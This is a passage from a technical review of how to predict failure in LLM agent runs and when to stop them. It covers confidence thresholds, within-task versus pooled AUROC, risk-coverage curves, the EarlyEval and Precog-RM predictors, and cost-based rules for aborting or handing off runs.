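Li and colleagues then compared two ways to act on low confidence. The first, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), is applied during the run. When the agent's confidence in a step falls below a threshold, here 0.8, the agent reconsiders that step using its own explanation of why it was unsure. This method is based on the assumption that early errors spread through the rest of the run and become irreversible. The second, BrowseConf-Neg, is applied after the run ends. If the final confidence is below 0.9,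 the agent is told that its previous answer was probably wrong and starts again, for up to ten runs in total.

Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets. Accuracy also kept rising with each extra attempt. For web research, these results are a good reason to wait for the final confidence. They are weaker evidence against aborting runs early, because the method that did worse spends extra steps trying to repair a run instead of aborting it. If confidence averages 77% at halfway, a threshold of 0.8 probably sends the agent back to reconsider many steps that were fine.

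### Reversible and lasting actions

A web search changes nothing, so an agent can abandon it and lose only the steps already taken. A coding agent changes files and settings, which can limit what it does next. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that early confidence should be more predictive in coding than in web search, and they tested this on the command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.0.

| Model | AUROC at 20% | At halfway | At the finish |
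|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

The halfway figures, from 0.66 to 0.78, are clearly higher than in the search tasks. The agents also switched less, with at least one switch detected in 50% of runs and an average of 2.1 switches per run. Both findings fit the idea that lasting actions make failure visible sooner.

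*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) complicates this by measuring more directly when coding runs went wrong. The researchers took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, all on issues that the agent solved in some attempts but not others. For each run, they restored the project to its state after many different steps, let the agent continue repeatedly from each one, and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate at each step is an experimental estimate of the probability that a success predictor has to guess from the record. Each run required an average of 331 continuations.

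The biggest drop in the chance of success came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step where it happened was a read in 81% of cases, close to the 75% of all steps that were reads. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent's attention to the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 continuations to 0 in 32.

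In most of these runs, the agent's chances fell before it had changed any code. A wrong idea about the bug probably stayed in the agent's context and guided everything it did afterwards. Lasting changes to files may still matter on TerminalBench, but they can't be the main reason these SWE-bench runs failed. The exact steps at which the chances fell are uncertain, because the full procedure picked out the right step only 28% of the time in simulations, and in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

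A failure may be hard to detect early even when an early step decides it. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read each complete run and mark the first mistake. The models identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A live monitor has less to work with than these models did, because it sees only the steps taken so far, and the decisive step may look like any other read operation at that point.

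### Rounds and percentages

The games in Ruan and colleagues' study were much shorter than the searches. TextCraft, where an agent makes an item by following recipes, lasts at most 20 rounds, and the shopping game WebShop at most 10. More than a third of the runs ended within two rounds. A prediction after round 1 of a two-round game comes halfway through the run, which in an average BrowseComp run would be step 16. An agent's first action may show whether it has understood a recipe, but the outcome of a search depends on pages the agent has yet to read. Even in the games, success was sometimes hard to predict after the first round. With Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, the probe was close to chance until after round 2.

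Much of the literature measures progress as a percentage of the run, as Li and colleagues do. *TRACER* (2026) reports that its monitor detected 97% of failures by Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail customer-service tasks within the first 20% of the run. A live monitor can't use such a checkpoint because the run's final length is unknown. At step 10, an agent may be halfway through a 20-step run or one eighth of the way through an 80-step run.

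Testing a predictor at a percentage of the run can also leak the outcome. At the 25% mark, a predictor has seen 5 steps of a 20-step run and 20 steps of an 80-step run. The amount of text therefore reveals the final length, and failing runs tend to be longer. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* measured this effect with a rebuilt version of a published failure predictor. The predictor's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed step where it had seen a similar amount of the run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

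The same leak may have helped the running minimum in Li and colleagues' study, since the lowest of many confidence scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. But comparing runs at the same percentage of their length can also hide useful information. At step 15, one agent may be about to finish with a good answer while another is still lost. A live monitor could use that difference, but comparing both runs at their halfway points removes it. An operator therefore can't tell from the 0.60 at halfway how well stated confidence would work at step 15. Li and colleagues also excluded runs of fewer than 11 steps from this analysis, which again requires knowing the final length.

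### Hard tasks and bad runs

The two studies also used different signals. Ruan and colleagues tested both hidden states and observable behavior on the same games. Predictions from behavior were barely better than chance in the first round and became informative around rounds 3 and 4. Hidden states seem to contain useful information sooner, but it may be about how hard the task is rather than how well the run is going.

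*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates the problem with two issues from Django, a Python web framework. An agent solved one issue in 9 of 10 attempts and the other in 1 of 10. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and scores every attempt at the first issue 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1. There are 10 successes and 10 failures, so there are 100 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 81 pairs, the success is on the easy issue and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same issue, so their scores tie, which counts as half right. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it can't tell a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same issue.

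In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC,

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. In this small example w is 18%. In the large collections of runs that the study examined, w was at most 0.07%, so the pooled figure contained almost no information about whether a predictor could tell good attempts from bad ones. Pooling several agents adds a further problem. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that the score can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are useless, because it also rewards telling strong agents from weak ones.

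Once the comparison was within tasks, most of the early signal disappeared:

| Runs | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Llama 3 models | Failure rate of the task, no view of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent, Llama 3 models | Behavior over 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent, Llama 3 models | Behavior over 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-rebench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Behavior over 2 to 20 turns | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |

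EarlyEval, the predictor by Shi and colleagues, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the SWE-rebench runs before the agent had done anything. But its AUROC among runs of the same task stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

The study also tested hidden states, using ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks by two open-weight models. Probes over the first ten turns had an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 for both models. For one of them, Laguna-XS.2, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55. The hidden states did identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on, and the repository can strongly indicate how difficult a task is.

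Ruan and colleagues kept training and test tasks separate, so their probes couldn't memorize which tasks fail. But the probes could still learn to recognize difficult recipes, and the published AUROC pools all tasks, so task difficulty could explain much of the first-round result. It could also explain part of the TerminalBench result, because that AUROC pools easy and hard tasks too.

Task difficulty may not be the only early sign of failure, though. Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its chance of success, rewarding statements that matched the eventual outcome (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*). In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the reward. The within-task AUROC stayed at chance, so the agent had learned which tasks it would fail but not which attempts at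 a given task. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step (95% interval 0.11 to 0.43) and by 0.07 over the first three. Every attempt at a task starts from the same text, so the first-step gain must come from the action the agent had just chosen. The estimate of that gain is imprecise, but it suggests that the first action can sometimes reveal a bad attempt.

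Hathidara also tested a predictor that used only the step number. Over all steps in ALFWorld, it separated steps in failed runs from steps in successful ones better than any of the trained agents' confidence scores did, because long runs mostly fail and late steps therefore come mostly from failed runs. Over the first three steps, it was no better than chance. An AUROC that pools predictions from all steps can therefore be high even when the predictor gives no early warning.

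Failure may also be harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models on LiveClawBench, a mixed set of agent tasks, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. Li and colleagues saw no such trend. Kimi K2.6 had the highest success rate of their five models and the highest halfway AUROC, 0.67, although that figure was calculated across all tasks together.

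A predictor that recognizes only task difficulty can still save money, because many failures come from tasks that the agent almost never solves. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.6-27B solved 77 of 150 issues in all eight attempts and 28 in none, and those 28 account for well over half of its failures. But an operator who can recognize such a task could decline it or send it elsewhere before the agent's first step. On LiveClawBench, predicting an attempt's outcome from the results of other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding the complete current run raised it to 0.923.

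### Learning from earlier attempts at the same task

Precog-RM, Gill and colleagues' model, avoids the difficulty problem by comparing a run with earlier attempts at the same task. It turns each action and each result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network condenses the sequence into a point. Precog-RM does the same for the earlier attempts, normally four successes and four failures, and finds the center of each group. The closer the new run is to the center of the successes, the higher its estimated probability of success.

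A version for unfinished runs stops as soon as either outcome reaches a set probability. Gill and colleagues tested it on tasks that the agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped early | Correct predictions among them | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.9 | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| BFCLv3 (function calls) | 0.9 | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.8 | 69% | 74% | about twice as many |
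| BFCLv3 (function calls) | 0.8 | 56% | 77% | about twice as many |

Stopping 45% of runs saved 20% of the steps, so if the stopped runs were of average length, they stopped a little past halfway on average, well after the first round. The accuracy on τ²-Bench was slightly lower than a threshold of 0.9 implies. This accuracy also differs from alarm precision, because the stopped runs include predicted successes, which an abort trigger would let continue.

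Most of the predictors that did badly within tasks had no other attempts at the same task to learn from. Precog-RM does learn from such attempts, which may help it find a signal the others miss, because the signs of a bad attempt could differ between tasks. The benchmarks and models also differ, so this explanation is uncertain.

The early predictions were close to chance at every threshold on AgentClinic, where an agent questions a simulated patient and orders tests. Gill and colleagues suggest that success there often depends on the model's own medical knowledge, which may not show in the questions it asks. At a threshold of 0.8, Precog-RM let 75% of these runs continue to the end.

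## How does stopping more runs change the failure rate of the rest?

When Gill and colleagues lowered Precog-RM's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, it stopped more runs but predicted a smaller share of them correctly. Every trigger involves some trade-off of this kind. The risk-coverage curve, the usual way to show it, plots the failure rate of the runs that finish against the share of runs that finish.

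Suppose that, without a trigger, 600 of 1,000 runs would succeed and 400 would fail. A trigger stops 30 of the runs that would have succeeded and 120 that would have failed. The other 850 finish, so coverage is 85%. Of the runs that finish, 280 fail, so the selective risk is 280/850 = 32.9%, down from 40%. But the number of solved tasks also falls, from 600 to 570.

Aborting these runs leaves 30 fewer of the 1,000 tasks solved, even though the success rate among finished runs rises from 60% to 67.1%. Someone who sees only the finished runs would think the agent had improved. Aborting a run can't turn a failure into a success, so for a fixed set of runs it can only lower the number of solved tasks or leave it unchanged.

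Selective risk is also easy to reduce. If F is the agent's failure rate, R the failure recall and A the false-alarm rate, then

selective risk = F(1 − R) / [F(1 − R) + (1 − F)(1 − A)].

The failure rate among finished runs, or selective risk, is lower than the original failure rate F whenever the trigger stops a larger share of failures (R) than of successes (A). A poor trigger that stops 240 of the 400 failures and 300 of the 600 successes still lowers the selective risk from 40% to 34.8%, although it halves the number of solved tasks. A lower selective risk therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many successes the trigger stopped.

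In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) use a related measure called generalized risk, which divides the remaining failures by all runs, including the stopped ones. It is the chance that a new task will run to the end and fail. In the 1,000-run example, it falls from 40% to 28%. This measure also doesn't count the stopped runs that would have succeeded.

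### Drawing the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, draw the curve by trying every score in a test set as the threshold. If s is a run's score and τ is the threshold, then

coverage(τ) = runs with s ≥ τ ÷ all runs

selective risk(τ) = failing runs with s ≥ τ ÷ runs with s ≥ τ.

For a trigger with several gates and one threshold, s is the lowest prediction at any gate, because a run has to pass all of them. Here is the calculation for five runs:

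| Threshold | Outcome of the run added | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Success | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Success | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Failure | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | Success | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | Failure | 100% | 40% |

Each row lowers the threshold just enough to let one more run finish. The risk drops between the third and fourth rows because the predictor gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one. With thousands of runs, the curve is smoother and usually rises with coverage.

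Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, drew such curves for 16 agent systems that audited medical records. A typical question was whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent finished its audit and stated its confidence, so no computation was saved. Across all 375 cases, GPT-5.4 was wrong 27.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 27.5%. On the half of the cases where each was most confident, the failure rate fell to 20.8% for GPT-5.4 and 16.3% for Sonnet 5.

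Some points on a curve may be impossible to reach, because no threshold can separate runs that have the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the Gemini models assigned 100% confidence to as many as 73% of their answers.

### Perfect and useless predictors

A useless predictor puts runs in random order, so the runs that finish fail as often as the rest. Its curve is a flat line at the overall failure rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as a baseline. A perfect predictor scores every success above every failure. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a formula for the best possible accuracy. In terms of risk, for an agent with success rate a and a trigger with coverage c, it is

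lowest possible risk = 0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a.

For the 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Trigger | Runs stopped | Coverage | Selective risk | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 40% | 600 |
| Useless | 150 | 85% | 40% | 510 |
| The example | 150 | 85% | 32.9% | 570 |
| Perfect | 150 | 85% | 29.4% | 600 |
| Perfect | 400 | 60% | 0% | 600 |

A live predictor is unlikely to reach the perfect curve, which requires knowing the outcomes. Shen and colleagues found prefixes from which the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. A predictor has to give all 32 the same score at that point because they share a prefix, so even the best one would mix some successes with failures at an early gate.

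Rabanser and Papernot also show that rescaling the scores does little to improve the curve. If a correction changes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.6, the runs stay in the same order, so a threshold adjusted to match stops the same runs and the curve doesn't change. Improving the curve requires ordering the runs better, for example by using more informative inputs. A trigger with several gates is a partial exception, because a different correction at each gate can change which prediction is a run's lowest.

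The flat line is also easy to beat, since long runs and hard tasks fail more often. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin used a stronger baseline, which ranks attempts by length alone. Their own method predicts failure from how an agent's reasoning moves between general ideas and details. On a set of olympiad-style science problems, it gave higher accuracy than ranking by length at every coverage level. It did not work on runs by Qwen3-30B or on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond.

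### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. For the five runs above it is (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40)/5 = 0.197. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random. Lower is better. With many runs, a useless predictor has an area of F, and Geifman and colleagues show that a perfect one has an area of about

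F + (1 − F) ln(1 − F).

When 40% of runs fail, the area under the curve of failure rate against the share of runs kept is 0.40 if runs are stopped at random, and 0.094 if every failing run is stopped before any successful one. Geifman and colleagues subtract this perfect-ordering area from the measured area to allow for some tasks being harder than others.

Without that correction, the area reflects the agent's accuracy as much as the predictor's quality. In the medical audits, Chatrath and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 between an agent's accuracy and its AURC. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best AUROC, 0.711. But GPT-5.5, with an AUROC of 0.652, had a better AURC than Qwen (0.172 against 0.219) because it was right 75.7% of the time and Qwen only 66.4%.

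Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to failures with high scores. Among 1,000 runs, a failure with the highest score adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle of the ranking. The top-scored failure adds only twice as much if the area is computed from generalized risk.

AURC also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose for an abort trigger. In the 1,000-run example, a trigger that keeps 95% of the successes lets at least 570 runs finish, so its coverage is at least 57%. Coverage below that is irrelevant to the trigger, but it makes up more than half of the range that AURC covers. The failure rate and the number of solved tasks near the intended threshold are more useful.

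### Compute as a third quantity

Stopping an agent midway also saves computation, so an operator has to weigh the failure rate of finished runs, the number of solved tasks and the amount of computation used. The timing of the check affects all three.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 runs takes 40 steps, and the trigger in the example checks once, after step 10. It stops 150 runs with 30 steps left in each, which saves 11.3% of all steps. If a check after step 30 instead caught 240 failures rather than 120, with the same 30 false alarms, the selective risk would fall to 21.9%. But the trigger would save only 6.8% of all steps, because each stopped run would have only 10 steps left.

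The difference is smaller if most of the compute goes to rereading the history, which grows with every step. The early check then saves about 14% of the reading and the late check about 12%.

*Early Classification of Time Series*, a 2024 survey, describes the same conflict for any system that receives measurements over time and has to decide when to stop waiting. More data makes a correct decision more likely, but a later decision is less useful. With agents, waiting wastes steps only on runs that the trigger eventually stops, since a run that finishes would have used those steps anyway.

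Waiting for more turns does seem to improve predictions of failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* followed 63,657 runs by Llama 3 models, all at least ten turns long. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. The same runs were included throughout, so the rise can't come from short runs dropping out.

If a trigger mainly recognizes hard tasks, there may be little reason to wait until a run is under way to use it. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continue or Restart?* that such a trigger is just a late task filter, and that declining the same tasks before the run is strictly better. In their study of 147,002 coding runs, a neural monitor that had seen 20,000 tokens had a within-task AUROC of 0.50, which means it did no better than chance at distinguishing failing from successful runs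 of the same task. But the early steps slightly improved predictions of which tasks would fail, so an operator who filters in advance would have somewhat less information.

Saved computation can also be used to attempt other tasks, so with a fixed budget and plenty of tasks waiting, a trigger could in principle raise the total number solved. The *Disentangling* study tested this by replaying recorded runs of Laguna-XS.2 on 250 coding tasks under several token budgets. A trigger that checked after five turns solved no more tasks than attempting them all in turn. Choosing tasks by their average computation and another model's success on them solved 17 to 49 more tasks than the trigger. The comparison favors choosing tasks, because that method used each task's average computation, which would have to be known in advance. Even so, the result suggests that a weak predictor may be more useful for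 deciding what to attempt than when to stop.

### EarlyEval as a measured curve

EarlyEval, which Shi and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how these quantities change with the threshold on real runs. It has two predictors, one for success and one for failure. Each is a set of decision trees whose inputs are the text of the run and counts of events such as edits, errors and repeated actions. When either predictor's confidence reaches the threshold, EarlyEval halts the run and records the predicted outcome as the score. A higher threshold therefore halts fewer runs.

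Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs by 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 37 agents on TerminalBench and 22 agents on Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require many different tools. They trained the predictors on all but one agent, then tested them on that agent. Agents on TerminalBench often share a model or a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's actions. In one TerminalBench test, they also removed every agent with the tested agent's model from the training data. In another, they removed every agent with its scaffold.

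Stopping runs that are predicted to succeed makes sense in benchmarking, where the developer wants only the score. But a user who asked for a bug fix needs the fix, and a run stopped early may not have produced one. Only the failure predictor's results are therefore relevant to deciding when to stop a deployed agent.

On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval saved 26.0% of all steps. Stopping runs that were predicted to succeed accounted for 10.6 percentage points of that, and the failure predictor alone saved 15.4%.

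Errors can also cancel out in a benchmark score, because recording a failure as a success raises the score and recording a success as a failure lowers it. On SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 0.75, using the success predictor alone changed agents' scores by an average of 5.8 points, but using both predictors changed them by only 4.1. In deployment, stopping a run that would have succeeded loses that success, whatever happens in other runs.

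The table gives the failure-only results, with coverage converted to the share of runs that finish. The last column is the share of all runs that set off the trigger but would have succeeded.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Coverage | Alarm precision | Steps saved | Successes lost, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 71.1% | 87.4% | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.90 | 79.5% | 93.9% | 21.6% | 1.3% |
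| SWE-bench Verified | 0.97 | 89.6% | 98.3% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.75 | 63.2% | 84.8% | 44.3% | 5.6% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 80.7% | 89.4% | 24.6% | 2.0% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.97 | 96.4% | 95.8% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.75 | 76.6% | 87.0% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.90 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
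| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.97 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Toolathlon | 0.75 | 50.0% | 89.6% | 41.9% | 5.2% |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 72.4% | 96.6% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Toolathlon | 0.97 | 90.6% | 99.4% | 7.5% | 0.1% |

Selective risk, the failure rate among runs that aren't stopped, also depends on how many runs would fail if none were stopped. If 35% of runs on SWE-bench Verified would fail, for example, selective risk would be 27.7% at a threshold of 0.97 and 13.7% at 0.75.

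Lowering the threshold adds alarms that are less reliable than the average alarm. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.75 halts another 8.4% of runs. Of all the runs halted at 0.75, 87.4% would have failed, but only about 72% of the additional ones would have. An operator deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the failure rate of the additional runs.

The success predictor was less reliable. Its precision was 88% to 94% on SWE-bench Verified, but on TerminalBench with a new scaffold it was 61.4% at a threshold of 0.75. On Toolathlon it stopped 1.6% of runs at that threshold and none at 0.90 or above.

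A new scaffold also hurt the failure predictor more than a new model did. At a threshold of 0.90 on TerminalBench, the predictor saved 24.6% of steps with a new model but only 5.0% with a new scaffold. Shi and colleagues explain that the scaffold determines the order and rhythm of the steps, which the predictors rely on. But much of this drop seems to come from lower confidence scores, which an operator can offset by lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the predictor saved 19.9% of steps with a new scaffold, compared with 24.6% with a new model at 0.90, and in both cases it lost successes equal to 2.0% of all runs.

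The predictors might save a smaller share of steps on a company's own tasks. Shi and colleagues tested them on agents left out of training but didn't leave out tasks, so the predictors had usually been trained on other agents' attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictors could also compare the agent's work with the official fix, which doesn't exist for a new bug. That comparison added little, since the two predictors together still saved 24.7% of steps without any information about the official fix, compared with 26.0% with it.

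Familiarity with the tasks could matter more. When the *Disentangling* study trained EarlyEval on one set of coding tasks and tested it on another, the pooled AUROC reached 0.77 by the end of the run, but the within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58. Shi and colleagues found that removing the task description hardly changed their results. Their predictors may still rely on recognizing tasks, because file names and error messages in the commands and their output could identify the task.

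## Where should the threshold be set?

When Shi and colleagues lowered their failure threshold on SWE-bench Verified from 0.90 to 0.75, they saved another 8.7% of all steps but lost another 2.3 successes per 100 runs. If every step costs the same, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about four times the average cost of a run. They list a cost of $1.43 to $1.87 per issue for a frontier model, which puts the limit at roughly $5 to $7, and most bug fixes are probably worth more. The right threshold therefore depends on the value of a solved task, which a risk-coverage curve doesn't show.

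### A threshold from costs

Let B be the value of a success and L the harm from an undetected failure, such as a faulty patch that reaches customers. Let c be the expected cost of finishing the run, and r the value of stopping now, for example because someone else can take over. If the run succeeds with probability p, finishing it is worth pB − (1 − p)L − c on average. The agent should continue when

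pB − (1 − p)L − c > r,

which is the same as

p > (r + c + L) / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Here it is for B = 20 and c = 2:

| Value of stopping (r) | Harm from an undetected failure (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| 5 | 30 | 37/50 = 0.74 |

In the first row, a run with a 15% chance of success is worth finishing because finishing takes few resources and stopping has no benefit. A hand-off worth 5 raises the threshold to 0.35. If a failure can also go undetected and cause harm of 30, the agent should continue only when it is likely to succeed.

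The second row assumes that the agent can't hand off later if it carries on, but often it can. If tests reveal the failure at the end and the hand-off is still worth 5 then, continuing risks only the 2 it costs to finish, so the threshold drops to c/(B − r) = 2/15 = 0.13. An early hand-off is worth much more when there is a deadline or when the agent could do damage in the meantime.

The value of a hand-off also has to come from somewhere. If the person or model that takes over succeeds with probability q and costs h, then

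r = qB − (1 − q)L − h.

With q = 0.75, h = 10 and L = 0, this gives the 5 in the table. With L = 30, it gives −2.5 if failures after the hand-off also go unnoticed. Aborting is worth 0, so it is then the better way to stop, and the threshold is 32/50 = 0.64. The 0.74 in the table applies only if the person who takes over can recognize a failure before it does harm.

The value of q is easy to overestimate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) tested hand-offs from a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, on 257 short Python problems. The larger model solved 80.9% of all problems, but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the smaller one had failed. With B = 20, h = 10 and L = 0, a hand-off is worth 6.2 if q is 80.9% and 1.1 if q is 55.7%. The true value lies between these, because a trigger also hands off some problems that the smaller model would have solved.

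For a coding agent, stopping can also mean submitting the patch it has already written. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found that Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. With a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80% to 87% of these runs. They tested a rule that stops the agent as soon as the same patch has passed twice. Over 386 new runs, the rule cut cost by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point, though a drop of more than 2 points could not be ruled out. If both estimates are taken at face value, the rule is worth using when B, the value of a solved task, is less than 23 times the average cost of a run. Yang and colleagues report cost and solved tasks separately and do not choose a value for B.

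The cost rule generalizes the rule Chow published in 1970. Chow assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and d to rejecting a case, so B = 0, L = 1, r = −d and c = 0, and the threshold becomes 1 − d. If d is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 80%. Chow's rule has no c because a classifier already has its answer when it decides whether to give it, while an agent still has to pay for the rest of its run. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which d varies from case to case. Agents need something similar, since some tasks are much more expensive to hand off than others.

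### Past and remaining costs

The rule leaves out money already spent, because stopping won't recover it. Suppose a success is worth 20, a whole run costs 10, and the chance of success is 30% throughout, with L and r both 0. Before the run starts, the expected gain is 6 and the cost is 10, so the agent shouldn't attempt the task. But if it has already started and spent 8, finishing costs 2 for the same expected gain of 6, so it should continue. An operator who counted the 8 already spent would abort and give up an expected profit of 4.

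The threshold in this example falls from 0.50 to 0.10 during the run, so no fixed threshold is right for the whole run. A fixed threshold of 0.10 would let too many bad runs start, and one of 0.50 would stop many runs that were almost finished.

The remaining work doesn't always decrease steadily. An agent that seemed close to a fix at step 30 may have to start over at step 40. If the model processes its whole history again at each step, about three-quarters of the total processing remains when half the steps are done.

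Failing runs tend to be longer, so c also depends on p. Suppose that finishing costs 1 more if the run succeeds and 6 more if it fails. When half of all runs succeed, the average remaining cost is 3.5, which would put the threshold at 0.175. A run with a 20% chance of success is above that threshold, but its expected remaining cost is 5 and its expected gain is only 4. Using the expected cost at each p raises the threshold to 0.24. An operator therefore needs to forecast the remaining cost as well as the chance of success.

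### The value of waiting

In practice, an agent can take one more step and then decide again whether to stop, an option the discussion so far has left out. Continuing is therefore worth more than it would be if the agent had to finish the run.

With B = 20 and c = 2 again, and L = r = 0, finishing a run that has an 8% chance of success is worth 0.08 × 20 − 2 = −0.4, so the simple rule stops it. Now suppose the next step is a test that costs 0.2. It has a 20% chance of raising the probability of success to 0.40 and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero. After a good result, finishing is worth 0.40 × 20 − 1.8 = 6.2. After a bad one, the agent stops at no further cost. Taking the step is therefore worth 0.20 × 6.2 − 0.2 = 1.04, so the agent should continue.

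The average forecast is still 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, but the test helps by letting the agent avoid the remaining 1.8 when the result is bad. With a test like this, continuing is worthwhile at any probability of success above about 0.013, far below the 0.10 from the simple rule.

The general method works backwards from the last step. If k is the cost of one step and V_t(p) is the value of a run at step t, then

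V_t(p) = the larger of r and −k + average of V_{t+1}(p_{t+1}).

The average is over all the forecasts the agent might have after the next step. At the last step there is nothing more to learn, so the choice is between r and pB − (1 − p)L. The values at the last step determine those at the step before, and so on back to the start.

Shaikh proves that the best policy has one threshold for each step, provided that the signals at different steps are independent given the outcome. These thresholds can rise or fall during the run. There is more reason to stop early when the rest of the run would use a lot of resources, but the chance of learning more is a reason to wait.

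In Shaikh's simulation, a weak model wrote 40-token answers and could hand off to a stronger model at any token. Working backwards gave thresholds that began at 0.02, rose slowly to 0.08, and jumped to 0.75 at the last token, when waiting had no more value. The simple rule's threshold began at 0.83. Since the weak model's average success rate was 60%, that rule handed off 62% of the questions at the first token. Working backwards was more accurate than the simple rule (96.0% against 93.4%) and had a lower cost per question (0.111 against 0.129).

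But a constant threshold, tuned on the same simulation, reached 95.8% at the same cost of 0.111. A constant threshold may therefore lose very little in practice, even if it is wrong in theory. The simulation's signals were also unusually informative and separated most successes from failures within a few tokens. Early signals from real agents are much weaker, particularly for distinguishing between attempts at the same task, so waiting another step will usually provide less information and be less worthwhile.

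Shaikh's test on the Python problems also used a constant threshold. At 0.5, the system handed off 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. The two models together wrote 2% fewer tokens than the small model would have written alone. Waiting for complete answers before handing off gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. But tokens from the larger model cost more, so the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens.

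A forecast of success doesn't measure how much an agent might learn from the next step. Feng, Zhang and colleagues show this in *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), using a system that decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts. Even a perfect estimate of the chance that the current tools are enough can't determine whether to add another, because that depends on how much the next tool would help and the resources it would use. They trained a model on the difference in payoff between stopping and the best way to continue, giving more weight to mistakes that reduced the payoff more. The model beat a threshold on predicted success in all ten main comparisons. *STARE* (2026) uses recorded runs in a similar way to train an agent to decide when to stop looking as it answers questions about long videos.

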